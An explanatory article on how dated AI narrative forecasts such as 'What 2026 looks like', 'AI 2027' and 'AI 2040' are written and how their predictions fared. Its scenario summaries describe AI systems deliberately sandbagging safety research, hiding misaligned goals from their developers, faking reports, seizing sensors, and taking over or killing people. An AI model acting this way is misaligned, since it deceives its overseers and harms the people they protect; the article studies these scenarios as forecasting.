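# How dated, month-by-month AI narrative forecasts are written

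## What a dated AI narrative forecast is

A dated AI narrative is a chronological story about the future of AI, with dates and specific events, which its authors offer as a serious picture of what could happen. Three are better known than the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) covers 2022 to 2026 year by year. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, starts in mid-2025 and slows to roughly a month at a time once it reaches 2027. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, describes an international deal that delays the most powerful AI until 2040.

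A dated AI narrative forecast follows one line of events, or trajectory, through calendar time and makes specific predictions along the way. In the March 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, a company runs 200,000 copies of a coding model at once. A month earlier, the American president considers nationalising that company but holds off after listening to advisers from the tech industry. These forecasts normally have an ending, though the 2021 essay lacks one because Kokotajlo posted it with the last part unfinished. A science fiction novel can have all of these features, but novelists don't usually offer to bet on their plots. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page invited bets from anyone who disagreed with a forecast in *AI 2027* and offered $100 to anyone who found an error.

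A dated narrative forecast differs from both a probability forecast on a single question and a set of contrasting policy scenarios. The AI Futures Project, for instance, publishes its team's probability distributions for the date at which AI will fully automate software engineering. These spread probability over many years but cover only that one event. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a set of policy scenarios. It uses two variables (fast or gradual progress, centralised or decentralised development) to build five scenarios with ten endings in total.

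Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, distinguishes predictive stories from prescriptive ones, which lay out a concrete plan and follow it through. *AI 2027* is predictive, and *AI 2040* is mainly prescriptive. Both come from the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Kokotajlo, its executive director, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks high on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard. Dean forecasts chip production, and Halstead forecasts AI capabilities. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote *AI 2027* to make it readable.

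### Terms the stories rely on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but people usually mean a system that can do most of the intellectual work a capable person can do. *AI 2027* uses the term about as loosely when its leading company announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI. The forecast defines superintelligence more precisely, as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

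Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff is the period after that, in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters treat the two as separate questions because someone can expect AGI soon and a slow takeoff, or AGI late and a sudden one. The median of a timelines forecast is the date with half the probability on each side, and the mode is the single most likely date. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' mode for AGI was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later.

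Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *AI 2027* puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. The first fictional model in the scenario takes 10²⁷, and the company's new data centres will be able to train one with 10²⁸. That is five hundred times the figure for GPT-4, although *AI 2027* rounds it up to a thousand.

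AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms, meaning training methods that get more out of the same chips. The authors attribute about half of current progress to algorithms. The AI R&D progress multiplier applies only to this half. It is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. Early in the fictional 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so the leading company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI.

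This multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so a huge increase in coding labour can produce a fairly small multiplier. It leaves out compute, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so when the multiplier reaches 10 by June 2027, total AI progress is only about five times faster than normal.

The multiplier also measures speed relative to ordinary human research. The authors give a made-up example. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. A multiplier of 100 would then halve it every 3.65 days. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the accelerated research would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

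The last term comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and colleagues report METR's findings that the horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. They reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled human years.

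### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time and posted it on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In the fictional 2022, the big technology companies all have models trained on images and video as well as text, and tune them to answer questions or make conversation. The chatbots are fun, erratic and not very useful. By 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and the hype is, in Kokotajlo's word, "insane", even though most of the apps built on these models don't work.

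In the 2024 chapter, nobody trains a substantially bigger model. The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies spend their money refining the models they have. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Much of the chapter is about propaganda. Governments, campaigns and platforms start tuning language models to shift people's opinions and using polls to measure the results.

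The milestone for 2025 is that AIs match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They do this with what Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, programs that split a job among many calls to a model and are then trained as a whole by trial and error. Designers shift their focus from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps to see whether the AIs will behave treacherously, and the results are so mixed that anyone can find support for any view.

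In 2026 the same technology finally produces AI assistants that do useful economic work. Chips run short again and investors are excited, but world economic growth is about the same as before. The internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, many of which now complain about their situation because users find that more interesting than hearing them deny having feelings. The story ends there, but in a continuation that Kokotajlo drafted and never published, AIs take over in 2027.

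### OpenBrain and DeepCent

The closest thing *AI 2027* has to a main character is OpenBrain, a fictional American AI developer invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors trail it by three to nine months, and the leading Chinese company is called DeepCent. OpenBrain's successive models are named Agent-0 through Agent-4.

In 2025 the public gets its first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as ordering a burrito, instead of just answering questions. They fail often enough that they aren't widely used, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but specialised agents are already changing the professions of coding and research. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and decides to focus on AI that speeds up AI research, because it expects whoever automates the most research to move fastest.

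The bet begins to succeed in 2026. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, and the company later sells a version that is ten times cheaper. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, much of it older hardware. Its leader responds by nationalising AI research around DeepCent and sending most new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By the end of the year, the stock market has risen 30%, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people have marched against AI in Washington.

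From January 2027 the chapters are monthly. OpenBrain now trains Agent-2 almost continuously and keeps it in-house, where it triples the pace of algorithmic research. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agent-3 arrives in March. Its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because there isn't enough compute to test all the ideas. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add.

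The authors attach a date to each step up in ability:

| Milestone | Meaning in *AI 2027* | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
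| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The last two dates apply in only one of the two endings. The endings diverge after a discovery about Agent-4, which by September is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals OpenBrain did not intend, and it plans to align its successor to itself. Agent-3, whose job includes checking Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that they had been doing that work badly on purpose. Other tests are also alarming, but none is conclusive. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about the misalignment. A joint committee of company and government officials must then decide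 whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

In the race ending, development continues. The AIs spread through the government and the military, oversee a rapid build-up of robots and, once they have enough robots to no longer need people, release a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its companies' compute and brings in outside researchers, who switch to models whose written reasoning humans can read. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The committee uses its power reasonably well, though readers may see this as luck.

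### The 2040 plan

*AI 2040* begins on much the same course. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement of 9 July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. The authors wrote this story to recommend a policy. They don't expect governments to adopt it, but they do intend the story to predict what would happen if governments did.

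Alexander, who wrote some of *Plan A*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) the narrative rule that America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it really would, including by cheating. The deal that the two powers reach in 2029 therefore has to work even though each expects the other to break it. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because so few firms can design or make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side may inspect. *Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive.

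Under the deal, AI companies stay in business but must do their research in the open. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as wanting transparency about "everything but the model weights". China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could most easily seize them, so that if the deal collapses, each country would destroy its own machines rather than lose them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, written by a reader, quotes the plan's name for this arrangement, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

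In the early 2030s the two governments raise their shared limit on AI capability. In the middle of the decade they stop at about the level of the most gifted humans and put billions of these AIs to work inside guarded data centres. The AIs work on medicine and economic growth, but above all on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend. As AIs take over office work, Americans receive a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation.

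Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander reports that the authors left the method for auctioning off the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried about how policymakers in Washington would react to it.

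## 2019 to mid-2021: from sketches of catastrophe to vignette workshops

The dated narratives grew out of undated stories. An influential early one is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He expected AI to go wrong in two ways, one slow and one sudden, and argued against the popular picture of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly defeats everyone.

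In the slow version, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and the goals they can't measure lose out. Trial and error can easily find the message that will get Bob to vote for Alice, but helping Bob work out whether he should is much harder because trial and error can't settle that. So companies use AI to raise profits and police forces use it to bring down complaints, and for a while both do well. Later the profits come from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints fall because the system suppresses them. Because people do get richer for part of this time, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

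In the sudden version, training searches through a huge number of possible AI behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. An AI that seeks influence for its own ends will score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. At first these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail and the damage spreads to others. Once people can no longer recover from a failure on that scale, the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave.

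Some of the details are vivid, such as an automated company running off with the money and automated forces ignoring an order from military leaders. But the actors are "corporations", "investors" and "some states", and most of the events happen "eventually". Nobody in the story makes a particular decision on a particular day, and the story has no figures for how much computing power anyone has or how many AIs are running.

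Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Every added detail also has to come true, so a story with a date, a company and a president's decision can't be more probable than the same story without them. But leaving out such details gives readers less to check. Christiano's story doesn't include Washington, for example, so readers can't object that he got its reaction wrong.

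### Critch's interchangeable details

On 31 March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells several short stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI is to blame. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors instead of one.

In the main story, which Critch called the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another. They switch to digital currencies because waiting for human-run banks wastes time, which also leaves regulators without a paper trail. They sell people so many cheap goods that it's hard to show a court any harm. By the time people realise that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too much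 to stop them. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then rewrote the story with different details, showing the deletions and additions in the text. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Everybody still dies. Critch argued that competitive pressure drives the outcome, whoever carries out each step. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the rest keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

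Offering three versions is a clever way to handle the improbability of details, since a reader who rejects one may accept another. But it helps less than it seems to, because Critch chose which details to vary. Regulators fail in all three versions, so a reader who doubts that they would fail has no alternative.

A fourth version is much more concrete. On Day 1 a fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency, GasCoin, and releases free software for building organisations that negotiate and trade by themselves. Five of these exist by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60, and by Day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One of them starts a project to give people free homes and hires roughly 100,000 carpenters, who work with robots in teams of ten and can finish a house in six hours. The project builds 10,000 houses a day, about as many as the world's cities were already building.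 At the start of the second year, one of the organisations brokers a deal to rid the world of nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to pressure them to agree. Three of the organisations, including the one behind the free homes, begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

These numbers let readers check whether the story is consistent. A hundred thousand carpenters make 10,000 teams of ten, so the housing figure works if each team builds one house a day. But readers can't check the story against events, because Day 1 could fall in 2025 or 2060.

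### A story with its doubts attached

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written a few months earlier. Outer alignment is the problem of training an AI towards the right goal. Christiano assumed for this story that inner alignment, the problem of getting the AI to adopt the goal it is trained towards, turns out to be surprisingly easy.

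AI systems run factories, invest money, help choose weapons and design other AI systems, until people can judge them only by results. Some of the early results are fake. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything looks fine.

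People respond sensibly each time, penalising the fraud in training, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras and satellites. But this trains the AIs to prevent any report of trouble rather than the trouble itself. Eventually the AIs take over the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

This is more specific than the 2019 story. It includes Amazon and the Department of Defense, and the United States won't stop the boom unless China does too. It still has no dates, and no named official has to choose between stopping and carrying on.

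Christiano also listed three ways he thought his own story was unlikely. In it, alignment is harder, society copes better, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. If the three were independent, the chance of a future at least that extreme on all three would be between 0.1% and 0.8%. They aren't independent, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, but he clearly didn't mean the story as his best guess.

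He was also unsure about the speed. He guessed that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. The story is closer to the 3-year end, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower takeoff would be much less frightening because people would have time to fix things. He also doubted that society would be so united, and thought someone should write the messier version, in which AIs steal and commit fraud everywhere until civilisation collapses. He left out AI-assisted alignment research, although he expected a huge amount of it.

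A later reviewer of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* praised Christiano for flagging the unlikely parts, because this helps stop people from mistaking detail for plausibility. Christiano called the story the latest in a series of "gradually-improving stories" that a wider community had helped shape, and he meant to keep working on the parts that didn't make sense.

### The vignette workshops

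In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) pointed out that people tend to imagine AGI arriving in a world much like the present, even though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. One remedy is to reason so abstractly that the changes don't matter. He set out instead to list particular changes that might happen, so that people could check their reasoning against the list. Writing a story, unlike making a list, forces the writer to work out how the changes would affect one another.

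Kokotajlo and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, took up an idea from John Salvatier and held a small trial "Vignettes Day". Some months later they organised a larger event, with support from Kokotajlo's employer at the time, the Center on Long-Term Risk. It took place online on Friday 25 and Saturday 26 June 2021, so that people could come on the Friday if they thought of it as work and on the Saturday if they thought of it as play. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) told participants that they needed neither literary talent nor realistic views about the future, and that they could just criticise other people's stories instead of writing their own.

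The procedure was simple:

1. Write a plausible future history of the world, concentrating on whatever matters for AI.
2. Read other people's histories and criticise the implausible parts.
3. Revise and repeat.

The organizers hoped participants would come to understand their own views better. Participants could also add their vignettes to AI Impacts' collection.

Kokotajlo gave two examples of the criticism he wanted. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" This objection applies when the author has focused on the AI company and forgotten that other people are watching it and would react. To answer it, the author has to have the government act or explain why it doesn't.

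The other example is a story in which twenty nations promise one another not to build AI agents. The story includes the event but not its causes, and the critic asks for "more about why and how". The author has to work out what each country gains from the promise and how anyone would know if a country broke it.

Critch's fourth story answers the first question better than the second. Governments are slow to act against organisations that are handing out free houses and seem to be doing nothing but good. But the story spends only a sentence or two on every nuclear power giving up its weapons, and the only explanation is the deal itself and some visits from drones.

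### What the vignettes were for

AI Impacts' page *AI Vignettes Project*, published in October 2021, lists five purposes for the continuing project, and forecasting is not among them. The first is to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions, especially theories about how AI could cause extinction and proposals for keeping it safe. For example, someone who thinks that a treaty would keep AI safe should be able to write at least one believable story in which it does. Each step in the story has to be plausible, but the story doesn't have to come true. If nobody can write such a story, that counts against the view, although the writers may just lack imagination.

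AI Impacts also wanted to fill out the space of plausible futures, so that people's thinking would be less biased. This doesn't require accurate stories either, since nearly all the stories in a collection of many incompatible futures must be wrong. It does require variety, but people wrote whatever occurred to them, and AI Impacts admitted that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased selection.

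Two of the other purposes depend more on realism. One was to develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through. The dates can be wrong, but the causes and effects have to be roughly right, because someone who reads many stories in which governments never react will learn to expect that. The other was to notice recurring themes that may deserve more thought. A recurring theme is only evidence about the future if the writers came up with it separately. Christiano and Critch both described competition that makes it almost impossible to stop, but they were writing for the same community, so they may not have reached the idea independently.

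The remaining purpose was to keep a collection for other people to use, so the stories only needed to be as accurate as those people required.

AI Impacts added a stopping rule to the workshop procedure. Authors were to keep asking for comments and revising until the criticisms of realism died down. But criticisms can also die down because the critics are tired or share the author's assumptions. Authors also tend to answer criticism by adding an explanation, which can make the story less likely. If the twenty nations now sign their treaty after an AI disaster, the treaty makes more sense, but both events have to happen, so this version is less likely than "twenty nations sign a treaty" with no reason given. Revision does make a story more likely when the author replaces an unlikely event with a likelier one.

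AI Impacts added the vignettes it collected to *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), an online list it had started in April. Most of the vignettes were drafts that anyone could comment on. The list also included other stories that people had written to understand the future of AI, and mainstream fiction that AI Impacts found by asking on social media. Readers could filter the list by theme or by type of scenario, such as a fast takeoff, a government project or brain emulation (running a simulated human brain on a computer). AI Impacts also rated how strongly it recommended each work to people thinking about AI, based on how realistic it was, how easy it was to read and how well it evoked some useful intuition. A high rating therefore didn't mean that AI Impacts thought the story was likely.

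The project stayed small. AI Impacts had run two workshops by October 2021, and the count was still two when it updated the project page in August 2022. AI Impacts didn't say how many vignettes there were in total.

One reader posted a short vignette in the comments under the LessWrong announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*. In it, AI becomes able to produce convincing ideologies on demand. Ideologues crowd out the researchers in universities, neighbours fight small civil wars, and society struggles to make computer chips as good as the old ones. The technology for generating ideologies is also lost, because its inventors never shared it widely. People slowly develop immunity, and after many years of stagnation the culture is ready for science again. A survey of AI scenarios could easily miss this sort of future, since the damage AI does also halts AI progress. Like Christiano's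 2019 story, the vignette has no dates, named countries or quantities, whereas Kokotajlo's own contribution to the workshop, *What 2026 looks like*, gave every chapter a year.

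## August 2021: writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo used stepwise conditioning to write a chapter for each year. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, and asked what 2023 would most plausibly look like. Then he did the same for 2024, 2025 and 2026. He aimed to make the story realistic enough that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

Conditioning each year on the ones before it makes the years fit together. In his forecast for 2023, the biggest training runs use so much of Nvidia's chip output that larger runs are difficult. So in 2024 companies refine the models they already have, and by 2025 designers look for gains elsewhere and let the models run longer before they answer. A forecaster who treated each year separately could easily predict a severe chip shortage and a much bigger model for the same year.

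This method can miss the likeliest story. Suppose 2022 could go two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The likelier 2022 could lead to any of five equally likely versions of 2023, so each of those two-year stories has a probability of 12%. The less likely 2022 has a 90% chance of leading to one particular 2023, so that story has a probability of 36%. A writer who picks the likeliest option each year ends up with a 12% story and never considers the 36% one. The whole story also becomes less likely with each added year. If each of five chapters has an even chance of being roughly right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole story has about a 3% chance of being roughly right. Kokotajlo fully expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

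When Daniel Kokotajlo shared *What 2026 looks like* on a second forum the next day, under the username kokotajlod, it still had its original subtitle, *Daniel's median future*. The phrase is loose, since a story has no median, but presumably he meant that its events moved at a pace he considered neither unusually fast nor unusually slow. His median AI timeline was then about 2029.

### Forwards and backwards

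One reason Kokotajlo gave for working this way was that authors usually write stories backwards. They choose an ending that will entertain readers or support an argument, then arrange events to reach it, whereas reality "proceeds from past to future". A novelist who wants AIs to take over in the last chapter needs the safety team to miss a warning in chapter three, whether or not a real team would miss it. A writer working forwards has to decide what the team would do about the warning before knowing where that leads.

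However, he had a fair idea of the ending all along. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, he called the trends he had used the "skeleton" of the story, and they already pointed to an AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He based the ending on these trends, which other people could dispute, rather than choosing it for dramatic effect.

His other reasons were more modest. Writing out a concrete example can show that something is more or less plausible than it seemed, and most serious discussion of AI used abstractions such as GDP acceleration. People had found Christiano's undated stories helpful, and Kokotajlo wanted more detail. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a trajectory giving world GDP for every year until an "insane intelligence explosion". Shlegeris couldn't write a consistent one except for a ridiculously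 fast takeoff. The essay only partly meets that request. It has no GDP figures, only the claims that AI's effect on growth is too small to detect in 2024 and that growth still hasn't accelerated in 2026.

Kokotajlo found the writing hard. He had to make things up to get enough detail, and he kept asking himself what would really happen, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Many times he decided that a step seemed implausible, couldn't think of a better one, and moved on. He didn't mark these steps. The omission matters more here than in an ordinary list of predictions, because each chapter takes the events of the previous one as fact. Readers can't tell which parts of the 2026 chapter depend on a step in the 2023 chapter that seemed implausible to him.

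### From text prediction to bureaucracies

The best part of the essay is a chain of reasoning about what people would do with language models. The leading model in 2021 was GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given. Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that GPT-3 would free-associate from a prompt for perhaps a short paragraph, and that it could add single-digit numbers correctly a bit more than half the time with every trick available.

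A model that predicts text well can, with further training, write text that people want to read. The result is a chatbot, and in the essay the big companies have chatbots in 2022.

Such a chatbot produces a small piece of text with each pass through its network, and Kokotajlo compared a single pass to a snap judgment. But the model can write down an intermediate thought, read it back and continue from there, so that many snap judgments together produce something more like reasoning. He called these texts "notes to self", and researchers now call the technique chain of thought. In his forecast for 2024, it works less well than people had hoped. The models get distracted and their notes turn into gibberish.

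The next step is the bureaucracy, in which one model calls another and a third checks the result. Kokotajlo's example is an assistant told to buy a USB stick. One part of the program passes the request to a "smart buyer", which searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Another part might build websites. In 2022 programmers assemble these bureaucracies by hand from written prompts, and they aren't very useful. But apps that people use generate data that companies can train better models on. By 2024 bureaucracies can do impressive things, though they can't do most tasks acceptably every time. In 2025 developers replace many of the handwritten parts with trained ones, which leads to the working assistants of 2026.

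In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how he had done this. Kokotajlo said he started with existing technology and kept asking what the obvious next step was. He couldn't remember whether anyone was working on bureaucracies at the time. This reasoning is good for putting developments in order, since nobody can build a team of chatbots before there are chatbots. It doesn't tell you whether a step will take six months or four years, and Kokotajlo thinks he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

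### The borrowed trends

He relied on other people's work for his numbers, especially that of Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI progress from the cost and supply of computing power. In the essay, better algorithms and data cut the compute needed to train a giant model by a factor of ten between 2020 and 2025, and compute becomes ten times cheaper. A model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 therefore costs ten million in 2025. He also extrapolated the growth in model size that Cotra and others had described, which gave the essay's models trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

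Kokotajlo made two adjustments to Cotra's figures. He expected costs to fall and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than she did in the near term, and companies to be a bit less willing to spend.

A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Alexander's later verdict that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task. Over five years, training becomes about four times more efficient at 30% a year and about 240 times more efficient at 200%. Kokotajlo's factor of ten was therefore closer than Cotra's figure but still far too low. On spending, he moved away from Cotra's forecast, which turned out to be about right.

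His dates were surprisingly accurate given how far off his inputs were. The trends should have made his AIs arrive too late. Either he overestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve, and the errors partly cancelled out, or he chose the dates more by his feel for the next step than by arithmetic. Both explanations fit his remark about luck.

### How the predictions turned out

The table sets the main dated claims against what happened, drawing on Collier's interview and on Alexander's list of errors.

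| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year | 2023 | Largely right: costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022, over a year earlier |
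| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda becomes widespread and effective | 2024 to 2026 | No clear sign of it on that scale |
| AI matches expert humans at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022, more than two years earlier, with an important qualification |
| Designers make models run longer before answering | 2025 | Right |
| The internet splits into separate political territories | 2026 | It hasn't |
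| AI assistants do useful work | 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low: Kokotajlo puts it in the billions |

Cicero, the AI that played Diplomacy, did as well as good human players only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. Kokotajlo recalls that its makers kept it anonymous because their tests suggested that players who knew could trick it into giving up its resources.

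The more serious mistake was about the role of the game Diplomacy. In the essay, developers turn chatbots into agents by training language models on games, whereas real developers trained their agents on coding, mathematics and web research. The essay's 2026 builds on its 2025, so the assistants also play video games with their users. Kokotajlo now thinks he should have made more rough estimates of costs and revenue, because processing a game's images in real time takes a lot of expensive computation and the feature wouldn't bring in much money.

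Still, the assistants arrived in the year the story predicted. There were several ways to train an agent, so a wrong guess about one of them had little effect on whether agents would arrive. The propaganda forecast was more fragile because the separate territories and the deadlocked politics all depend on AI becoming good at shifting opinion. If it doesn't, nothing else in the story is likely to produce them.

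In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be openly left-wing and willing to use moderation to influence debate. Kokotajlo assumed that this would continue, that AI would make moderation more effective, and that the right would build its own platforms in response. Instead the companies became less eager to moderate and some backed Donald Trump, a change Kokotajlo told Collier he "basically missed". Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Truth Social and Bluesky exist, but they didn't need AI to get started. Early on, Katja Grace told Kokotajlo that he was probably exaggerating how many Americans got their news from social media, since many older people still relied on television, radio and print, and he added her correction to the text.

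But later in the same interview he was less sure that his prediction was wrong. He thought the effect might be negligible, or exactly as large as he had predicted but unnoticed, because bot farm operators don't publish their results. If so, the prediction was too vague to be shown wrong. A better version would have named a measurement, such as the share of political posts written by bots.

Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories and how much AI would help design chips. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long anything takes in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth, saying that he hadn't predicted robots everywhere and had, if anything, underestimated how fast AI would spread through society. That is a fair defence of the essay as a whole, but it doesn't do much to answer Collier, because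 new chip factories were the main thing the essay expected anyone to build quickly.

Collier thinks the essay's prediction about safety researchers' traps and their confusing results certainly came true in 2025. In the essay, researchers can also get an AI to argue that Islam is true. Kokotajlo included this as a control, because if you can talk a model into anything, its willingness to press a "kill all humans" button doesn't prove much. He later tried this on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. He had also predicted that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly AI-written in 2025, but neither he nor Collier could remember one. The essay also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate but lost.

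The most unusual prediction was that market pressure would produce chatbots that talk about their feelings instead of denying them. Kokotajlo considers this partly right. Early chatbots flatly denied having feelings, and some companies have since moved away from such denials. But he thinks he put too much weight on market forces, and Collier pointed out that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have chosen their chatbots' personalities out of conviction.

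### An outside grader

In February 2025 a LessWrong user published *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which grades 35 claims from the chapters on 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 claims entirely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims entirely right for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader thought that the technical claims had done better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated the technology. But Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

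The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It also wasn't fully independent, because the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Lifland hadn't checked every prediction and didn't endorse every score. One of the 35 claims was that in 2022 "the hype is building", an easy prediction to get right in a growing industry.

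Even counting the essay's predictions takes judgment. The grader used o3-mini, an AI model, to extract them, and it found two that the grader had missed. It also scored the predictions for 2022 and 2023, and its correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

People disagree about the grades too. The LessWrong grader ranked the prediction that 2024 would have no substantially bigger models among the three most impressive, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some. Alexander lists the prediction about export controls as an error, while Collier gives credit for it despite the date. Kokotajlo wrote only that the chip battle was in full swing in 2024, which was true. His estimate for the largest training run in 2024, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is much easier to judge. A commenter on the evaluation pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 ×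 10²⁵.

### What one success is worth

The 19 correct claims are much weaker evidence than 19 independent successes would be. Anyone who foresaw in 2021 that language models would become popular products would also have predicted the hype, investment, start-ups and revenue. The incorrect claims cluster around propaganda in the same way. The essay is more realistically seen as a handful of large predictions. Kokotajlo was right that language models would become chatbots, then reasoners, then agents, but his prediction about politics was wrong.

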